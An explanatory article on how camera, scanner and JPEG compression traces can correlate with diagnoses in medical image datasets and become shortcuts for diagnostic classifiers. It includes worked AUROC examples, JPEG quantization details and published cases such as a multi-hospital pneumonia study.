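# Camera, Scanner and JPEG Compression Confounds in Medical Image Datasets

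## How an image's origin can pass for a diagnosis

A medical image dataset is a collection of radiographs, scans, photographs or microscope images, each labelled with the patient's diagnosis. Developers use these datasets to build diagnostic image classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a disease is from an image. Every image also carries traces of how it was taken and stored, such as noise from the camera's sensor or the coarseness with which JPEG compression rounds fine detail. Although these traces are not signs of illness, they may correlate with the diagnosis in a particular dataset, for example if one clinic photographed the people with the disease and another photographed those without it.

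An *acquisition confound* is a property of how an image was taken or stored that correlates with the diagnosis in a dataset but is not a sign of the disease. If a trained model uses that property to make its predictions, the property is a *shortcut*. Not every confound becomes a shortcut, because a model trained on the dataset may make its predictions without using it.

### Training and scoring a classifier

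Developers start with images whose labels ideally come from something better than the image itself, such as a biopsy or a laboratory test. They divide the images at random into a training set and a test set. During training, software runs the network on the training images, compares its scores with the labels, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. Nobody specifies which features should count, so the network can use anything in the pixels that lowers the error, whether it is the border of a lesion or a slight colour cast from the lens. The developers then run the model on the test images, which were not used in training, and compare its scores with the labels again.

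Turning a model's score into a yes or no requires a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whose scores reach the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whose scores fall below it. Lowering the threshold catches more diseased patients but also flags more healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists the AUROC among the essential measures to report, but adds that no AUROC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

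### Two cameras

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, camera A photographed 80 of the diseased patients and 20 of the healthy ones, and camera B photographed the rest. A model that detects only the camera gives every picture from camera A the same high score and every picture from camera B the same low one. It would flag 80 of the 100 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and classify 80 of the 100 healthy patients as healthy, a specificity of 80%.

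The AUROC compares each diseased patient with each healthy one, which gives 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the diseased patient's picture came from camera A and the healthy patient's from camera B, so the scores are in the right order. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, the cameras are swapped and the order is wrong. The remaining 3,200 pairs share a camera and tie, and each tie counts as half a success, following the formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). The AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, even though the model's only information about disease comes from the camera.

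The same model gives very different figures once the pairing of cameras and patients changes:

| Who takes the pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairing as in the training data | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Camera A photographs everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Camera B photographs everyone | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Pairing reversed: camera A takes 20 of the diseased and 80 of the healthy | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |

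With a single camera, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.50. With the pairing reversed, only 400 pairs come out in the right order, and the AUROC is (400 + 1,600) / 10,000, or 0.20. A model with no usable information should score near 0.5. To score much lower, it needs a cue that points the wrong way in the new data. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) produced this effect on purpose. They applied coarse JPEG compression to 1,000 skin-lesion images, more often to malignant ones, trained classifiers, and tested them on a set where only the benign images were compressed this way. As they strengthened the link between compression and malignancy, performance dropped below chance. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used chest radiographs with no planted cue, and one of their models still fell from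 an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out images from its training sources to 0.38 on images from elsewhere.

A held-out test set has the same flaw as the training set when both come from the same collection. If the developers in the two-camera example set aside a random half of their patients for testing, 50 diseased and 50 healthy, they should expect camera A to have photographed about 40 of the diseased patients and 10 of the healthy ones. The number of diseased patients photographed by camera A will vary a little by chance, but rarely outside 36 to 44, so the camera-reading model will usually show a sensitivity between 72% and 88%. Testing more patients, or averaging over many random splits, would narrow that range around 80% and make a misleading figure more precise.

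Relying on the camera is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that dataset bias would show up even in a "perfect" model, one with no error on its training data or on an identically distributed validation set. In the two-camera dataset, the camera is evidence about the diagnosis, because a picture from camera A is four times as likely to show a diseased patient as a healthy one. A model that ignored this would score worse on the test half than one that used it.

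A shortcut rarely has to replace the medical signal entirely to change a model's diagnosis. Suppose a lesion's appearance favours disease by 3 to 1, and that in this dataset camera A favours disease by 4 to 1 while camera B favours no disease by 4 to 1. A model that combines the two kinds of evidence correctly for this dataset multiplies the odds. The odds of disease are then 12 to 1 (92%) if the picture came from camera A, but 3 to 4 (43%) if it came from camera B. With a threshold of 50%, the model flags one patient and clears another whose lesion looks the same.

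In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the extreme version of the two-camera case, a dataset in which one instrument took the images of all the diseased patients. The FDA warns that the spurious correlation is particularly hard to identify when the confounder is present in both the development and validation data.

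### How the link arises

A camera can end up predicting a diagnosis even when nobody has been careless, though carelessness makes this more likely. It happens most simply when the cases are collected in one place and the controls in another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive radiographs from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and their negatives from an older hospital archive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such a dataset to study it in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, describes poorly documented "remix" datasets of this kind and cautions that the problem extends beyond COVID-19. Collecting cases and controls in different years has the same effect. Ben Ahmed and colleagues remark that a radiologist, too, would find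 it easier to pick out COVID-19 cases by the year of the radiograph than by the image.

Within a single hospital, good care can create a link between device and diagnosis. A patient too ill to stand gets a radiograph in bed from a portable machine, while a patient who walks in gets one from a fixed unit. A dermatologist who finds a mole suspicious may photograph it with a better camera. In both cases clinicians choose the device based on what they suspect, so the device used for each image in the dataset reflects that suspicion.

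Even a study that uses one machine can be confounded if it enrols its groups one after the other. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, note that sensors degrade and that software updates and maintenance alter a device over time. If a team images its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, any change in the machine during that year will correlate with the diagnosis. They add that in a small dataset, chance alone can leave one device with a disproportionate share of the patients who have the disease.

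Differences can also arise after the images are taken. Two groups of images may come from the same camera, but if only one group passes through a journal's PDF, a website or a different export program, it can end up with a different size or degree of compression. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found that many of the COVID-19 images they had used in earlier work came from the PDFs of publications, at reduced resolution and after undocumented processing.

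### Three questions that need separate answers

Anyone who suspects that an attribute such as the scanner is a confound has to ask whether the dataset links it to the diagnosis, whether the image reveals it, and whether the model uses it. In published arguments, researchers often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, usually by concluding that the diagnosis depends on the scanner because a network can recognise the scanner.

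You can check whether camera and diagnosis are linked by counting the labels for each camera, without looking at any images. The strength of the link is called *utility*, which measures how much knowing an attribute tells you about the diagnosis label. In the two-camera dataset, someone who knows the camera can guess the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't.

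*Detectability* is how well one can recover the attribute from the image itself after accounting for the diagnosis. The adjustment is needed because, in the two-camera dataset, a network that recognised only the disease would name the right camera for 80% of patients, even if the cameras left no trace in their pictures. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this effect by leaving the images unchanged and giving each one an invented label that tended to go with malignancy. Networks trained to predict the invented label performed well above chance, but the apparent detectability disappeared when the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

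An attribute's utility and detectability can differ in real data. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, on scales where 1 is the maximum. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.424) but had a utility of 0.000. The patient's age had some utility (0.035) but low detectability (0.112). An attribute needs both to serve as a shortcut, and even then the scores describe a risk for models in general and don't establish what any particular model does.

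Finding out whether a network uses scanner information requires examining the network itself. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes a network that held this information but apparently did not use it. The study trained the network to tell which of four standard views of a fetus an ultrasound image showed, then froze it. A simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features could predict the scanner with an AUROC of about 0.91. Yet the directions in feature space that separated the views were almost unrelated to those that separated the scanners. When the study discarded images so that each view came mostly from one scanner, the two sets of directions began to align, most strongly in a network trained on both tasks at once. The paper acknowledges that alignment does not reveal which task depends on which, so this is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answers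 would be. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls for stronger evidence before concluding that a model relies on a cue: altering the suspected cue, breaking its link with the label, or comparing the same tissue under different acquisition conditions.

Bender and colleagues examined all three questions in one study, with real data that closely resemble the two-camera example. The study used photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. The calf images came from 295 people, about half of them with peripheral artery disease, and were taken on two machines of the same commercial model. Even after extensive correction of visible artefacts, a network told the two machines apart with an AUROC of 1.0. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

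The authors then varied the strength of the link between machine and disease by choosing which people to include. They measured it with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no link and 1 or −1 for a complete one; the two-camera dataset has a phi of 0.6. A classifier trained at a strength of 0.5 did well when the test data had the same link, but its AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. The AUROC of a classifier trained without the link stayed steady. Bias was already evident at a strength of 0.25. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to one machine imaging about 63 of every 100 diseased people and 37 of every 100 healthy ones, a much milder imbalance than 80 against 20. As the authors acknowledge, the two machines were different versions of the same model, so two identical units might be harder to tell apart.

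### What makes a reported accuracy valid

An accuracy figure is valid for diagnosis if it measures recognition of disease and would hold for the patients on whom clinicians intend to use the model. A figure can meet either condition without the other. If a hospital keeps sending its sickest patients to the portable machine, a model that recognises the machine will keep its AUROC of 0.80 on the intended patients for years. The model will still be worthless, because its output reflects the judgement staff made when they chose the machine, and it misses sick patients imaged on the other one. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* raises the possibility that a model that does recognise disease may lose accuracy on a new scanner that renders the same anatomy differently. A fall in accuracy at a new site is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it cannot prove one.

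"Validation" has several meanings. Machine-learning researchers often use it for the tuning of a model during development. The FDA asks device makers to avoid that usage and keep the word for evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Van Calster and colleagues call a test on a random split *internal* validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients, and a test in another place, period or setting *external* validation. For detecting acquisition confounds, the useful kind of external validation tests the model on patients and devices from a place that supplied none of the training data.

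Models do tend to score higher on internal test sets. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled a sensitivity of 0.94 from 14 studies with internal test sets and 0.85 from 16 studies with external ones, while specificity hardly differed (0.91 and 0.92). The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap, and the two groups of studies tested different models on different patients, so the gap is suggestive at most. It also has causes unrelated to devices, such as leakage, in which images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, also from 2026, reports that splitting by patient instead of by image lowered its model's mean AUROC from 0.976 to 0.934. Splitting by patient is good practice, but it does not remove an acquisition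 confound. In the two-camera example, nothing leaks because each patient has only one picture, yet the model that uses only the camera still scores 0.80.

No statistic computed from the images and labels alone can determine whether a feature associated with a diagnosis reflects the disease or the image's origin. Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal accounts can fit any dataset equally well, and that the same model may be appropriate under one account and inappropriate under another. Choosing between them requires knowing how the dataset was collected, including which machine imaged which patients, in what year, and which program saved the files.

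## How cameras, scanners and JPEG files leave traces in an image

Most clinical photographs reach a dataset as JPEG files, as do many radiographs exported from hospital archives. JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people rarely notice, and cameras and programs differ in how they set the amount discarded. This loss changes the pixels, so a network that receives only pixels can still pick up differences between files from different programs.

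### How JPEG rounds an image

Kee, Johnson and Farid, in *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers*, describe the sequence that JPEG software follows, with some variations:

1. The program converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values.
2. It usually halves the resolution of the two colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shifts the values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −128 to 127.
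4. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern. The first stands for the block's average brightness and the last for its finest checkerboard texture.
5. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The 64 step sizes together form the *quantization table*.
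6. It packs the whole numbers into a compact code, without further loss.

Most of the loss happens in the fifth step. If *F* is a coefficient and *q* its step size, the file stores round(*F*/*q*). Software that opens the file multiplies the stored number by *q* again, as ISO/IEC (1993) set out in the JPEG standard, and gets back only the nearest multiple of the step size. Suppose that a coefficient is 23, and that one program uses a step size of 3 for it and another uses 16:

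| | First program (step size 3) | Second program (step size 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | 23 / 3 = 7.67 | 23 / 16 = 1.44 |
| Round and store | 8 | 1 |
| Multiply back on opening | 24 | 16 |
| Re-save with step size 3 | 24 / 3 = 8, which opens as 24 | 16 / 3 = 5.33, stored as 5, which opens as 15 |

After the second save, both files have the same quantization table, but one holds 24 and the other 15. Re-saving a whole dataset with one common setting therefore doesn't erase the traces of earlier compression. The difference is clearer over many blocks. A file that was only ever saved with a step size of 3 can hold any multiple of 3. A file first saved with a step size of 16 held only 0, 16, 32, 48, 64 and so on, which the second save turns into 0, 15, 33, 48 and 63, leaving out the multiples of 3 in between. The pattern is less exact in real files, because software rounds the pixels to whole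 numbers between the two saves, which shifts the coefficients slightly. Forensic examiners still have methods for detecting double compression, although Kee and colleagues note that adding noise or shrinking the image can defeat them.

Users rarely see the quantization table. They choose a *JPEG quality setting*, usually a number up to 100, and the program converts it into step sizes, with lower numbers giving larger steps. This number is not part of the JPEG standard and is not stored in the file (Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*), so two programs set to 75 may compress the same image by different amounts. The file does store the table, which software needs to open the image. CCITT (1992), which issued the standard jointly with ISO/IEC, deliberately specified no default table and left the choice to each application.

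Manufacturers use different JPEG quantization tables. In the files Kee and colleagues compared, the brightness table of a Canon EOS Rebel XTi rises from 1 for the coarsest patterns to 6 for some of the finest, while that of a Nikon D40 never exceeds 3. *Digital Image Ballistics from JPEG Quantization* (Farid, 2006) had already proposed checking a picture's claimed source against a database of such tables. Kee and colleagues extended the idea to a signature of 576 numbers, which also covers image size, compression codes, the embedded thumbnail and the layout of the metadata. Among 1.3 million pictures from 773 camera and phone models, 62% had a signature unique to one model, and 99% had one unique to one manufacturer. Adobe Photoshop's signature matched none of the cameras.

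Those percentages overstate how much of the signature a diagnostic network could detect, because most of it is in the file's header and is lost when software decodes the image. Image size, quantization tables and compression codes alone uniquely identified only 12.9% of the camera configurations in the study. The network still has access to the quantization table's effects on the pixels, such as missing fine texture and gaps between permitted coefficient values.

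A model can also use the edges of the JPEG blocks. Because the program rounds each block separately, a smooth gradient that crosses from one block into the next may no longer join up. This leaves a faint grid with lines every eight pixels. *Image Downsizing and Compression Impacts on AI-based Medical Image Classification* (Hung, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this blocking. Cropping moves the grid, so if someone trims three pixels from the left side of a picture, the first line falls after the fifth pixel instead of the eighth. Saving the cropped picture as a JPEG again adds a second grid that doesn't line up with the first.

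Resizing also leaves traces. Software calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, with weights that depend on the interpolation method, such as bilinear or bicubic. Resizing changes the spacing of the JPEG block grid and the strength of the noise. Many networks take images of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, but images resized to match can still differ because of their original sizes. Suppose one hospital's pictures are 2,240 pixels wide and another's are 448, and the software averages all the pixels it merges. Each new pixel then combines 100 old ones in the first case and four in the second. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, it shrinks tenfold in the first hospital's pictures and twofold in the second's.

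### Photographs

A *device fingerprint* is the pattern of noise, colour, sharpness or defects that distinguishes one camera or scanner from another. Image-forensics researchers, who try to establish which camera took a picture, have mostly studied the part of it that comes from the sensor. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, explain that tiny manufacturing imperfections make every pixel slightly over- or underestimate the light that reaches it, always by the same proportion. The name for this is photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) builds on a standard model of it:

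recorded value = light × (1 + *K*) + other noise

Here *K* is a small constant that differs from pixel to pixel. A pixel with a *K* of 0.01 reads 1% too high in every picture the camera takes.

To extract the pattern, an examiner collects pictures from the camera, runs a noise-removing filter on each, and subtracts the filtered version from the original, which leaves mostly noise. Averaging these remainders, with more weight on brighter areas, cancels whatever varies between pictures and leaves the pattern they share. The examiner then extracts the remainder of the questioned picture and compares how well it correlates with the camera's pattern when the two are aligned and when one is shifted.

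Matching a picture to the individual camera that took it has become harder with phones, whose software adds patterns shared by every phone of the same model. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports diagonal patterns in several Galaxy models, and Apple's portrait mode adds synthetic noise to the background it blurs. Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones, with 20 reference pictures and 20 test pictures from each. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max with one version of its software, they recognised only 11.2% of true matches with the usual score, at a threshold that let through 5% of false ones. When they subtracted the picture's average score against other phones with the same model and software, the figure rose to 93.8%. Some phones improved much less, and the figure for the Google Pixel 10 Pro rose only from 50.8% to 60.0%. The individual pattern therefore seems to survive underneath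 the shared one, though no group had more than six phones and the method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates.

The sensor pattern shows that a fingerprint exists, but a diagnostic network would probably not use it most, because coarser traces are more likely to reach the network. Shrinking an image weakens the sensor pattern by averaging neighbouring pixels. Compression weakens it too. Ehrlich and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which low-quality JPEG compression harmed the identification of camera models more than the recognition of objects.

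One trace comes from how a sensor records colour. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, lists the resulting dependencies between adjacent pixels among the features that camera forensics usually relies on. Lenses also leave traces by darkening corners, bending straight lines and producing coloured fringes along edges. White balance, which scales the colour channels so that white objects look white, can give the same rash a different shade of red on two cameras.

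Sharpening is a more awkward case because it exaggerates edges, and dermatologists pay attention to how abruptly a lesion's pigment ends. A common method computes α × original + (1 − α) × blurred, where a higher α sharpens more. If α is 2, a pixel next to a darker area with an original value of 120 and a blurred value of 110 becomes 130. Strong sharpening could therefore make a mole look different to both a doctor and a network.

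Retinal photographs and dermatoscope images often have a much larger trace, a dark border that stays visible after ordinary shrinking and compression. A retinal camera photographs the retina through the pupil, and the retina typically appears as a bright disc on a black background. Images from a dermatoscope, the magnifier that a dermatologist holds against the skin, often have a similar border. The size of the disc, the softness of its edge and whether the frame cuts off its top and bottom depend on the instrument and on later cropping.

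### Radiographs and scans

The type of detector and machine affects how a radiograph looks. Computed radiography uses a plate that a separate machine reads, while digital radiography uses a panel that produces the image directly. According to *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, digital radiography typically gives better images at the same dose, and mobile machines usually give noisier images than fixed ones because their generators have less power. Hospitals use mobile machines for their sickest patients, whose radiographs are therefore likely to be noisier.

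Detectors also have fixed noise patterns. In 2014, Duan, Coatrieux and Shu adapted the camera identification method to radiography and could tell with good accuracy which of seven systems had produced an image. Their abstract is reproduced in Creach (2015), *Publication « Identification of digital radiography image source based on digital radiography pattern »*.

The operator's settings also affect the image. Raising the tube voltage gives the X-rays more energy and reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue. Raising the exposure reduces graininess, because relative noise falls with the square root of the number of X-rays the detector registers, so cutting the exposure to a quarter doubles the relative noise.

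The detector then converts exposure into pixel values according to its response function. Doubling the exposure doubles the pixel value if the response is linear, but adds a fixed amount if it is logarithmic. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* trained the same network three times to separate COVID-19 radiographs from controls, using different combinations of images from two institutions and three manufacturers. The networks generalised to another institution and to other devices with the same type of response function, but not to devices with a different type. The study identified the response function as the main obstacle to generalisation, ahead of the manufacturer's image processing.

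Image-processing software adjusts contrast, suppresses noise and sharpens edges before anyone sees the picture. According to *Recent Development in X-Ray Imaging Technology*, this can make both bone and soft tissue visible in one image without a second exposure. But manufacturers process their images differently. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, identify contrast and sharpness, which depend on the acquisition system and its settings, as possible shortcuts in chest radiographs. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, models for predicting breast density did significantly better on images from the same manufacturer as their training images.

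Exporting an image also leaves traces. Hospitals store radiographs in DICOM, a format that holds the picture with details of the patient and the examination. A DICOM radiograph often uses 12 bits per pixel, which allows 4,096 shades of grey, whereas PNG and JPEG images usually have 256. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (2026), a study of a model for detecting fractures in a small wrist bone, compares two ways of converting DICOM images to 256 shades. The first applies the display settings stored in the file, then rescales each image so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 255. The second maps the full range from 0 to 4,095 onto 0 to 255. If an image's values run from 200 to 3,000, a pixel of 1,000 becomes 73 by the first method, ignoring display settings, and 62 by the second.

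A doctor would hardly notice the difference, and neither method reduced the model's accuracy much. It was 92.0% with the first and between 91.4% and 91.9% with the second. A network might still detect the difference if two sources had used different methods. A converter can also make the cruder mistake of producing a negative if it ignores that some DICOM files store low values as white. PNG adds no loss, but it preserves the effects of earlier processing, and a DICOM file may already have gone through JPEG compression.

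Radiographs also carry visible marks. Radiographers place metal letters beside the patient to show left and right, and some systems write text into the image, such as the patient's position or the word "portable". Deleting the file's metadata doesn't remove this text because it is part of the pixels.

Networks can recover much of this information. In *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs* (2023), a network trained for the task identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of two, with 99.7% accuracy and its model, out of eight, with 97.8%, from images of only 224 by 224 pixels. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) instead fitted a simple linear classifier to the features that existing medical models compute from chest radiographs. The classifier identified the manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of the images and the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%. Always guessing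 the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9% of the images, and always guessing the most common institution for 20.3%. But hospitals with different scanners also treat different patients, so anatomy and disease may account for some of these results.

### Tests on general-purpose image encoders

Assigning the traces at random can remove that ambiguity. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) did this with everyday photographs, not medical images, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They examined 47 general-purpose encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images should get similar embeddings, and developers often build a classifier on top of an encoder instead of training a network from scratch. Some of the encoders had learned from labelled pictures, some from pictures alone, and some from matching pictures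 with their captions. This last group are called vision-language encoders, and OpenAI's CLIP is the best known.

Ramos and colleagues re-saved each training picture with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random. The settings combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with either full or reduced colour resolution. These settings are mild. Ehrlich and colleagues describe pictures above quality 90 as nearly identical to the uncompressed version. Ramos and colleagues then left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. With vision-language encoders, its accuracy could exceed 80%, compared with 17% for guessing. Because the settings were assigned at random, the classifier could not infer them from a picture's subject. It recognised the latest save even though the pictures had already been processed in various ways before the experiment.

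Vision-language encoders also made it possible to identify, with more than 80% accuracy, which of three levels of sharpening had been applied, or whether an image's size had been halved, doubled or left unchanged. The interpolation method was the hardest to identify, though accuracy with the best encoders was well above the 25% expected from guessing. Encoders trained only on images generally retained the least of this information.

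A camera can't be assigned to a photograph after it is taken, so the team needed a different design for cameras. They collected 356,459 photographs with intact metadata from Flickr and kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split between training and testing. People may choose different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers masked the central 95% of every picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising objects. If the mask is square, it leaves a rim about three pixels deep on a picture 224 pixels wide. With only that rim, classifiers using each of the vision-language encoders identified the camera's make from nine options with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This is far from reliable identification, but it used only 5% of each picture.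 Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subjects and cameras were correlated.

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether these traces interfere with recognising what a picture shows. They gave each test picture the label of the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. In one arrangement, training pictures of the correct category had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the opposite arrangement, only pictures of the wrong categories shared its setting, so a photograph of a dog matched the cats in compression but not the other dogs. Recognition improved in the first arrangement and worsened in the second, most of all for vision-language encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference.

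These arrangements are extreme, since each test picture needed its own version of the training set. In milder arrangements, where all the training pictures shared a single setting that differed from the test picture's or had settings assigned at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. An ordinary robustness test, which degrades every picture alike, would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong with the same encoders.

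For cameras, the team collected 730 new pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone, usually from 2018 or later, and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Encoders had to match a photograph to its partner among other photographs. Every encoder did worse when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder that ranked the right partner first almost every time when the wrong photographs came from the other type of camera could fall below 85% when they came from the same type. Sharing a camera type was enough to make photographs of different things seem more similar to the encoders.

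The cause is less certain. Developers of encoders that learn from images alone usually distort the colours and sharpness of their training images heavily, which may teach the encoders to ignore such differences. When Ramos and colleagues retrained a vision-language encoder with colour changes, random conversion to grey and random blurring, it retained much less information about processing and somewhat less, though not consistently, about cameras. But training distortions cannot be the whole explanation, because the SigLIP family of vision-language encoders retains relatively little information about JPEG compression without such heavy distortion.

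It is unclear how far this carries over to medicine. The signs of a disease can be much fainter than the difference between a dog and a cat, so a trace would compete with a weaker signal. Developers also often retrain the encoder on medical images, which may strengthen or weaken the traces it retains. There is a parallel in computed tomography, where *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) tested whether embeddings could retrieve relevant scans, and all the models performed near chance. The study's explanation is that scanner, protocol, patient characteristics and the extent of the imaged region can dominate similarity, so the nearest scans share acquisition characteristics instead of clinical findings.

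### Other ways compression changes results

Compression leaks the label only when it differs between images of diseased and healthy patients. Compressing every image the same way can still change a reported result, and such results are easy to mistake for evidence about shortcuts.

The simplest case is a loss of accuracy on degraded images. The scaphoid study took 640 wrist images, 46% of them with fractures, and compressed all of them to the same degree before testing the model again. Its scale measures compression strength, so higher numbers mean coarser images, the reverse of a JPEG quality setting:

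| Compression strength | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Share of flagged images with a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 88.5% | 92.6% |
| 30 | 89.2% | 84.4% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 86.9% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
| 70 | 86.1% | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| 90 | 76.6% | 91.2% | 68.5% |

The paper's text reports an accuracy above 81% even at the strongest compression, but its results list 76.6%. Moderate compression mainly made the model miss fractures. At the strongest setting, it found as many fractures as before, but nearly a third of the images it flagged had no fracture. Heavy blurring lowered accuracy further, to 72.0%, as did shrinking the whole radiograph to a width of 400 pixels before cropping, to 71.9%. Accuracy on screenshots from viewing software ranged from 78.1% to 86.3%, depending largely on resolution.

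None of this shows whether the model uses a shortcut, because the fractured and normal images underwent the same changes. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Hung and colleagues found that compressing and shrinking images did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a chest radiograph model or a brain tumour model. But the brain model was trained on healthy scans from one public collection and tumour scans from another, and the chest model's data also came from two collections. The features that survived compression could therefore have been signs of disease, marks left by the source, or both.

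Compression can also make results look better in tasks that don't involve diagnosis. *Subtle Data Crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies and computes the picture from them. Measuring only some of the frequencies makes a scan faster, but a reconstruction algorithm then has to fill in the rest. Developing these algorithms requires complete raw measurements, which are scarce. Some researchers therefore download finished pictures, convert them into artificial measurements, discard a portion, and check how closely the algorithm restores the original picture.

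If that original is a JPEG file, it has already lost fine detail. The algorithm then has less to restore, and the measured error doesn't include the loss because the reference image lacks the same detail. Shimron and colleagues trained and tested three kinds of algorithm on the same images with and without compression. The measured error fell as compression increased, even though the pictures got visibly worse. In one example at JPEG quality 75, the error was 30% lower than without compression, although the two reconstructions looked alike. In another hidden step, scanner software enlarges the picture by padding the measurements with zeros. Doubling the size this way lowered the error by 26% to 42%. An algorithm that scores well on such processed images may do worse on raw scanner measurements, where it also has to recover the detail that JPEG removes.

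## Documented cases in radiographs

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana, and trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether a neural network trained on one hospital's radiographs stays accurate at another.

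Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons. About four in five Mount Sinai radiographs came from portable machines, mostly because the patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also more inclusive, because the labelling software counted a radiograph as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Part of the link between hospital and diagnosis may therefore have come from differences in labelling rather than in disease.

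The hospital was easy to recognise. A network trained for that task named the right source for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The AUROCs for pneumonia depended heavily on which hospitals supplied the test images:

| Training images | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both together | Indiana test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
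| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None: each hospital's pneumonia rate serves as the score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.861 | 0.50 |

The last row is a rule that ignores the image and assigns each patient their hospital's pneumonia rate. It works like the camera-reading model in the two-camera example. Its AUROC is 0.50 within any one hospital and 0.861 across the NIH and Mount Sinai. When a score has only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here the sensitivity is 91%, Mount Sinai's share of the two hospitals' pneumonia images, and the specificity is 80%, the NIH's share of their images without pneumonia, so the average is about 0.86.

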